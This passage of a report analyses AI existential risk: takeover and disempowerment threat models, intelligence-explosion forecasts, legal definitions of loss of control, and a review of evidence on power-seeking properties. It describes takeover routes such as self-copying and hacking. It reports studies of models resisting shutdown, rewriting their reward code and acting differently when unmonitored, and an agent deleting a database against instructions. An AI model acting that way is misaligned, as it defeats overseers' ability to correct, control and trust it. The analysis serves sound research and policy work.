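### No deadline after a takeover

The main reply to RAND came a month later. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI might similarly take control of the world while killing relatively few people, or use persuasion and money to avoid much of the fighting. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

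The example is good evidence that taking control can kill far fewer people than extermination, but it also shows that control may not last, since Allied armies freed the Netherlands five years later. After a worldwide takeover, no outside army could free people, so they would have to free themselves or wait for the AI to fail.

RAND's four requirements would be easier to meet if the AI had already taken over. It would no longer have to hide, and it could take as long as it needed to learn to operate without people. Human resilience might then only delay extinction. If the survivors of a takeover had a 1% chance of dying out each year, they would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century and an over 99% chance within 500 years. In the earlier example, e would rise from 5% to almost 100%, and the eventual chance of extinction would be almost 2%, about the same as the chance of a global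 catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish between avoiding extinction for a finite period and avoiding it for good.

The calculation assumes that nothing ever ends the AI's control. If people also have a 1% chance each year of regaining control and then being safe, the chance that they eventually die out falls to about 50%. With a 3% yearly chance, it falls to 25%. An AI might also not want to kill people who can't threaten it, or might leave them enough land to live on. Having no deadline makes extinction likely only if the takeover is close to permanent and the danger to people continues.

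But if the takeover is permanent, humanity may have lost most of its future long before the last person dies, as in the example of the permanent dictatorship that ends when a volcanic eruption kills everyone. So the Observatory's reply is a better argument that an existential catastrophe can happen before extinction than that RAND was wrong about how hard extinction would be to cause.

One reader of the reply defended RAND on similar grounds, arguing that the study was about techniques that could kill everyone, so bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. The Observatory answered that killing people is much easier for someone who already controls them, as past genocides have shown.

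### Threats that are not on the list

The Observatory also complains that the RAND team gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three known threats, which is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives increased ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because of nuclear weapons. A careful 1925 study of whether humanity could destroy itself with known weapons would have missed nuclear weapons. If AI produced a century's worth of inventions in a few years, a list of threats from 2025 could become outdated much faster.

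Still, critics who appeal to unknown technologies can't say how these would work or how likely they are. When the same reader asked the Observatory for a concrete counterexample, the only one it gave was taking control first. New inventions could also make people safer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets might one day protect humanity from a global threat, though a hostile AI might follow people there.

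The study's results are best read as a minimum estimate of the danger, because they cover only what an attacker could do with three kinds of technology that people already understand.

### Deaths that nobody intended

The RAND team concluded that in all three of its scenarios extinction was implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, which sorts such deaths by who intends them, is broader. Its five categories cover every possible case, and they illustrate each with a story:

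| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Is extinction the aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy takes over farmland and people starve | No |
| States | Automated armies escalate a war faster than leaders can stop it | No, each side wants to defend itself |
| Institutions | A company fighting governments uses a biological weapon to gain bargaining power | Apparently not |
| Individuals | Small groups use AI to plan the death of everyone | Yes |
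| AI | AI rulers use the living world, including people, as raw material | Only as a means |

Critch and Tsimerman count deaths as intentional if somebody meant to kill even part of the population, whereas RAND requires the attacker to want extinction itself. So a war that nobody expected to kill everyone would meet Critch and Tsimerman's definition but not RAND's requirement.

The stories also have to meet a lower standard than RAND's, because killing almost everyone is enough. The war kills "almost all" humans, and the biological attack kills most of them. RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone and would need to know what happened to the rest, so these two stories don't refute its conclusion.

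The story in which nobody intends to kill is a better challenge to RAND's conditions. Robots gradually become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters. Farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up. A few people resist violently and die, but most starve because they can't afford food. The machines must still control physical systems and operate without people, as RAND requires. But they don't have to seek extinction or hide anything, because everything happens openly and much of it is legal.

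The pressure on the last survivors also continues after most people are dead, unlike the effects of a war. But the story ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans", and some might live on land the machines didn't use. To show that extinction would follow, Critch and Tsimerman would need to explain why the machines would use or poison nearly every habitable place. Their taxonomy also leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which they consider less urgent because it is slower, though a slow decline in births could end humanity just as surely if AI systems ruled permanently.

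### What RAND left open about power

In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution. He says people care a great deal about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. The difficulty of killing everyone gives this argument some support. But whether to stop also depends on the chance that people survive but permanently lose power, which the study didn't examine.

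Disempowerment would be easier to bring about than extinction for at least two reasons. Nobody would have to want people dead, and AI systems could keep relying on people to maintain them. Remote islands and stored food would offer little protection, because they would help people survive without helping them govern.

Alvin Moon, one of the three RAND researchers, has since worked on this problem. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to track which coalitions can settle a decision, how small they can be, and how many of their members are human.

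On a council of five people that decides by majority, any three can settle a question. If four AI systems also get votes, a majority is five, so the people can settle a question on their own only if they all agree. If another AI then replaces one of the people, the five AI systems can outvote the remaining four people. An AI could also gain power without a vote by choosing which options the council sees. If it narrows a hundred plans down to three, the people may never learn about the other 97.

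In the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human junta would also fit this description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how small it is. The model can measure how close a society is to that state, but showing that the society could never leave it requires a further argument. With enough time, people could overcome lost skills and the cost of removing AI. Boudreaux names a more lasting obstacle in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), which is that the AI systems in control might refuse to give power back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making, and keep enough human expertise to do it.

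## "AI as Normal Technology": does capability progress lead to decisive power?

Every route to catastrophe described so far requires AI to gain power as well as skill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater skill will give AI that power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can keep control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

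### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. If AI is one more tool, progress in AI makes *people* more powerful.

People who fear losing control of AI worry that more capable systems will first gain more power and then use it against human interests. Alignment researchers mostly try to prevent the second step because they doubt that anyone can prevent the first. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first by limiting what capable systems can access.

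"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to comparing AI with unaided people, because people will have AI too. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than follow its moves. But the paper expects few other tasks to be like chess, because chance limits how well anyone can do in many areas. For example, no amount of thinking will reliably predict a close election. The paper predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained human teams using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

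Like oversight by AI, AI assistance works only if the AI is aligned with the people it helps. People would also have to keep using their own judgement in research and military planning, instead of deferring to AI as completely as they do in chess.

### Why adoption takes decades

A company can release a model to the whole world in a day, but its customers still have to build products around it, change how they work and learn what can go wrong. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric power and gained little. Large gains took nearly 40 years because owners had to redesign their factories around the production line and change how they trained and organised workers.

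Institutions are slowest to adopt new methods where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Some failures of newer methods justify the caution. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, at which point a warning is too late to be useful.

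Some learning also has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning meant driving on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan adds that reliability lags behind capability. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company can assign it only those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it hard to use for anything important. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

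Unreliability is a good reason for a hospital to delay adopting an AI system, but it offers less protection against an attacker who loses little when an attempt fails. A system that broke into only 30% of its targets would still be very useful to a hacker.

### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of controlling AI that fall between giving the system good values and having a person approve everything it does, the two extremes on which debates often focus. Engineers already know many of these methods. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. An automatic cut-off can halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Designers can also give each system only the access its task requires, which is called the principle of least privilege, and make its actions reversible.

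"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will use these methods because poorly controlled AI makes for bad products. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where the market fails, regulators can step in, as they did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking.

But steamboat regulators were still there to learn from each explosion, while a catastrophe that allowed only one try would leave nobody to regulate afterwards. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is a large omission for this question, because automated armies are central to several of the routes to a permanent dictatorship or loss of power. Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that a single company might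 become so powerful that its failure would bring down civilisation, which they see as a reason to spread power more widely.

### When would AI progress feed on itself?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Each improvement would make the next one easier, so AI could far surpass human intelligence in a short time. Such an intelligence explosion matters because institutions might still be adjusting to last year's AI when they had to deal with something far more powerful, though the explosion would not itself be a catastrophe.

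Whether progress would speed up like this depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Researchers often measure progress by "effective compute", which combines gains from more computing power and from better algorithms. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the gain in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. The argument for an explosion on existing hardware relies on the gains from better algorithms.

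Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality whenever the total amount of research doubles. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so twice the quality means research at twice the speed. If one doubling takes a time T, the next takes

T × 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, new ideas get harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them, so progress stays steady. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

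| r | The second doubling takes | A thousandfold improvement takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Forethought and the research institute Epoch AI have estimated r from past progress in software. The estimates fall on both sides of 1 and have wide margins of error, so they don't settle whether an explosion would happen. The value of r would eventually have to fall as algorithms approached their physical limits, but an explosion that ended after a thousandfold improvement could still be very dangerous.

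Thorstad, who criticised the power-seeking theorems, also thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is weak. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, and that physics limits how far hardware can improve. For example, he notes that doubling the density of computer chips every two years or so came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

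This shows that ideas got harder to find, but r can still be above 1 when that happens. Over those four decades chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the chip industry also needed ever more expensive factories, and AI research needs computing power for experiments.

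### How much have experiments slowed the loop?

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

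Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double overall progress, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two:

1. Computing power for training contributes to progress too, so the algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, the labour must be four to nine times as fast.
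3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The same estimate also shows how strong the constraints on progress are, since researchers working ten times as fast have only doubled the rate of progress. For the acceleration to compound, AI has to keep improving fast enough to overcome those constraints.

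Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suspects that AI deserves less of the credit. A company with much faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and after allowing for this he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45.

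Ten times as much labour with the same computing power then gives only about 3.5 times the progress. For progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips, r in the earlier table would have to be above 1.8, instead of 1, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips or a law limiting computing power for research could slow an explosion.

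### Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long doubted that AI would soon automate most work. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics did most to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

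AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. But Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves a model and can run an experiment to find out.

Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that defining a good measure of "better" is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several measures, including how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are harder to game than an ordinary exam, but they don't test many of the abilities needed to run a company or an army. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people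 at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects better research methods to remove such weaknesses quickly.

Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) identifies the intelligence explosion as their main disagreement. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself by many orders of magnitude in the next three years on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

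Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's summary of his view. He thinks misaligned AI systems will probably be in charge within a few years unless companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then. In this report's terms, he expects disempowerment and is less sure of extinction.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even the lower probability justifies serious planning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the outcome they consider the median and give no probabilities, so someone could share their view of the most likely future and also accept Erdil's 10–20%. If, for example, there is a 15% chance of an explosion and one explosion in five ends in existential catastrophe, the risk from this route is 3%, even though AI most likely remains a normal technology.

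### Fast laboratories and slow offices

Outside the laboratories, AI adoption in 2026 looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI. A Gallup survey published in November found that 16% of US employees use it at work every day. People may also not use the better models available to them. In an earlier example from Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users were using the stronger models on a given day.

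AI labs' own use of AI has grown very fast. Anthropic says Claude writes most of its code and led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over one summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000.

Both sets of figures fit a world in which AI changes quickly and most institutions change slowly, but they weaken some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. The two wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, which is no longer true at the companies building AI. They also suggested that AI research might be stuck on established ideas, and left open whether AI could help. METR's findings suggest that it can, though perhaps by less than 80% of the acceleration. In his keynote, Narayanan said that AI was nowhere near the human ability to find surprising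 connections between distant fields, but Patel now sees mathematics as an example of AI doing this.

The evidence has weakened the idea that very capable AI will automatically transform the economy, since AI that can settle famous open problems has not yet replaced most office workers. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology* warns readers not to accept the essay's thesis just because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis is mostly about what happens after a model exists. By the same reasoning, an AI proof of a famous conjecture doesn't refute the thesis.

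AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption, speed limits on progress and the claim that control is enough without alignment. One argument for its position is that slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt more advanced ones. The 2026 figures don't show whether companies are holding back because institutions always take decades to change or because agents are still unreliable. If unreliability is the reason, adoption could speed up sharply once agents become reliable.

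### Three popular arguments against the worry

Many public critics dismiss existential risk from AI for other reasons. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of these critics' arguments and find none convincing.

According to the distraction argument, talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Even if warnings of catastrophe did distract people, they could still be true.

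According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through people's carelessness, poor judgement or malice, so society should reduce those and needn't study takeovers. But almost any disaster can be blamed on human frailty, including one that results from letting AI do too much of its own research. The claim is then true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Finding out which human weaknesses matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios that critics want to ignore.

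The checkpoints argument is the closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It holds that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy, connect it to weapons and fail to switch it off, and that they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", applies to the first.

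Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. They infer from the definition of superintelligence that it would find a way around each obstacle. This assumes much of what is in dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any AI would be so far ahead of people who have their own AI.

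Their doubts about the first checkpoint don't depend on that assumption. People may not recognise that the next system is dangerous, and competing companies may not agree to stop. An open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, but no leading laboratory paused. Least privilege and the other ordinary methods of control have the same problem, because somebody has to recognise which systems need strict limits and be willing to impose them.

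### AI that does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects best against gradual disempowerment. If handing work and decisions over to AI takes 40 years, voters and courts have time to notice what they are losing. Slow adoption protects less well against a coup, because a head of government can order an army to automate faster than the market would.

Slow adoption gives the least protection against a misaligned AI inside the company that built it. Laboratories use their own models for research before anyone else has them, so caution at hospitals and banks can't delay that use. Narayanan and Kapoor say that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, but a company that lets a model write its code and run its experiments has already deployed it where it could do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that loss of control might become more likely if AI can build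 its own successors.

Christiano goes further and thinks people might have very little chance of controlling or competing with an AI even if all its training took place inside a data centre (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year.

Narayanan would reply that many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, greater machine intelligence cannot remove the need for a ten-year clinical trial with thousands of patients. In the keynote, he distinguishes between self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that can do most valuable work, and superintelligence, and argues that none of these implies any of the others.

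This is a strong objection to the idea that self-improvement would quickly cure every disease. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an AI could take over, because an AI doesn't need a regulator's approval to steal money, blackmail an official or break into a computer. The AI might keep people alive because it depends on them to run power stations and factories, but it could still take control from them.

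Slow adoption could even help such an AI. If power companies and government offices take ten years to adopt better security software, they will defend themselves with old tools against a new attacker. An intelligence explosion would widen the gap. Erdil illustrates one as ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal speed. If that pace lasted, AI would make 40 years of normal progress beyond the systems a rule was meant for in the two years a regulator took to write it.

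Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate should centre on such an event, and a laboratory could lose control of a dangerous model without one. Audits, monitoring and least privilege might prevent that, but companies would have to apply them to their own research systems before releasing the model. Customers can't punish a company for poor control of a model they have never seen, so the market pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be weakest at that stage.

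## Loss of control in law, tests and real incidents

Laws can require AI companies to keep control of their models where market pressure is too weak to make them do so, and some governments have begun to write such laws. To write them, governments need to define loss of control. In car safety, a driver loses control when a skid takes the car off its intended path, and usually regains it within seconds. People who worry about existential catastrophe mean a loss that nobody can ever reverse. Most official definitions of AI loss of control fall between these two.

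### Four definitions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research compare two definitions of loss of control that large groups of experts negotiated. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, it means that nobody controls an AI system any longer and that there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, it means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The EU definition doesn't require the loss to last, so losing that ability for a minute would count.

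California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold of harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. Developers must publish how they assess the risk of a single incident on that scale, including one caused by a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Both duties apply whether or not anyone can regain control. The report is due within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

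In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Since matching human performance is enough, the ban would cover AGI too. The definition depends only on what a system can do, so it requires neither harm nor irreversibility. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

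These definitions can disagree about the same event. The table applies the first three to four imaginary cases.

| Event | Outside anyone's control, with no clear path back? | Loss of control in the EU Code's words? | Reportable in California as loss of control? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, and an engineer stops it | No | Yes, read literally | No | No |
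| A model disables the safety systems at a chemical plant, 60 people die, and staff shut it down within an hour | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model copies itself to servers that nobody can find, but has hurt nobody | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| A dictator rules forever through AI that obeys every order | No | No | No | Yes, if life under the regime is bad enough |

Something like the first case has already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after its users had told it not to change anything. They doubt that the EU Code was meant to cover such mishaps, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

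None of the definitions strictly requires irreversibility. The International AI Safety Report comes closest by requiring that there be no clear path to regaining control, but a path that is unclear at first may become clear later. Stix and colleagues note that the report's wording leaves open whether a very difficult and costly recovery would count.

This is mostly sensible for a regulator. After an irreversible loss of control, the regulator may no longer exist or may have no power to act on a report, so a reporting law needs a lower threshold. But the number of reports would then be a poor measure of existential risk, since California could receive a hundred reports of fatal accidents that people had quickly contained. Conversely, the dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without any loss of control in the official sense, because the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

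The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw an AI system before it causes harm if it has any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticises this list. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

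Reason is right that the bill is very broad. Someone who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery would reply that a law has to apply early to be useful. The bill's weak point is that it defines precursors by whether they "could lead to" superintelligence, without setting a minimum probability, so the definition could cover almost any useful advance in AI.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

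Stix and colleagues think a scale would help policymakers more than another single definition. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They plotted each of these by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

They therefore distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. A *bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, and the other four were strict, all ending in human extinction.

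The border between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. Their scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion).

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure used for extinction, scores 100. California's $1 billion threshold for property damage would score 61, almost exactly where Stix and colleagues begin to use the term loss of control. The trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise would score 81, well inside the range for bounded loss of control. His next premise, on which he and the superforecasters disagreed most, requires the disaster to grow into a strict loss of control.

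The scale works less well for the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show a one-day disaster that kills millions or a permanent takeover that kills nobody. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Its economic cost might look like zero if people permanently lost power but grew richer every year.

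Persistence is also different from irreversibility. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harmful process to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. If engineers switch off an AI after it has killed nearly everyone, they interrupt the harm, but the survivors may never rebuild.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and a malfunction might still occur even if researchers solved alignment. A malfunction seems much less likely to cause a permanent loss, though, because a broken system doesn't resist repair.

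### Control of AI, or control of what people care about?

Most definitions concern control of the AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest, so controlling the farm is not enough.

They list four things that a person, a group or humanity as a whole needs to be in control:

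1. the ability to set goals and change them later
2. a working loop of observing the surroundings, deciding what to do and intervening
3. enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
4. sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts of the system

Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply. If it stops obeying and engineers go back to operating the pumps by hand, the town has lost control of the AI but not of its water. However, the town may lose control of its water even while the AI obeys every instruction, if nobody can tell whether the AI's reports about water quality are true. This failure at the observing stage of the loop requires neither rebellion nor superintelligence. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and that this kind of loss has existed for a long time.

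This definition covers gradual disempowerment, which most official definitions leave out. But it is so broad that losing control in this sense is often not a disaster. Chin and colleagues handle this by asking who has lost control and at what level. If a town loses control of its water supply, for example, its country can still send engineers. An existential catastrophe would be a loss at the highest level, in which humanity could no longer set or achieve goals for its own future, with no prospect of regaining that ability.

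### How good is the evidence from tests?

A regulator can't learn from a definition whether AI systems are likely to escape control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of whether AI models have the properties that would make this possible. It covers only AI that actively seeks power against its developers' wishes, not cases in which people willingly delegate their decisions.

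The eight properties assessed come from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Some studies bear on more than one property, so there are 25 assessments.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Range with stricter or more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals without help | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
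| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how developers score it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
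| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Three of the researchers independently scored every assessment on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property at all. For example, a model may recognise a test question because it was in the training data, which doesn't show that the model understands its situation. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property. A debate with volunteers, for example, covers only a small part of persuasion. *External validity* is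 whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". If any score was "insufficient", the evidence was rated speculative. Otherwise, if most scores were "reasonable", the property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the result. If most were "proceed with caution", it was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

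Lynch and colleagues put 16 leading models into fictional crises in which the models faced shutdown, and some took harmful actions to avoid it. But a model could preserve its goal only by causing harm, so the test might have measured problem-solving or role-playing instead of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Uuk and colleagues therefore scored the study "caution" on all three kinds of validity, which makes self-preservation weakly plausible.

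The reward-hacking evidence has a different weakness. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training didn't eliminate it. The experiment shows that cheating can spread from mild forms to serious ones, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training, where nobody arranges the tasks in that order.

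### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This describes the direction and quality of the evidence, and they stress that it isn't a probability. People who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both accept the verdict. They also don't combine the eight ratings into an estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

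The more easily such evidence can be explained in other ways, the less it should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that models would deceive people strategically in real use. A test result that is twice as likely if they would as if they wouldn't should raise that probability to about 18%, and four independent results like it should raise it to 64%. But if role-playing would produce the same result just as often, the probability should stay at 10%.

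However, the results in this review are not fully independent. The review uses the study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence of agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. It uses a study by Greenblatt and colleagues, which found that a model behaved differently when it thought it was unmonitored, as evidence of self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. These two studies are its only evidence of self-preservation, and a flaw they share would weaken several ratings at once.

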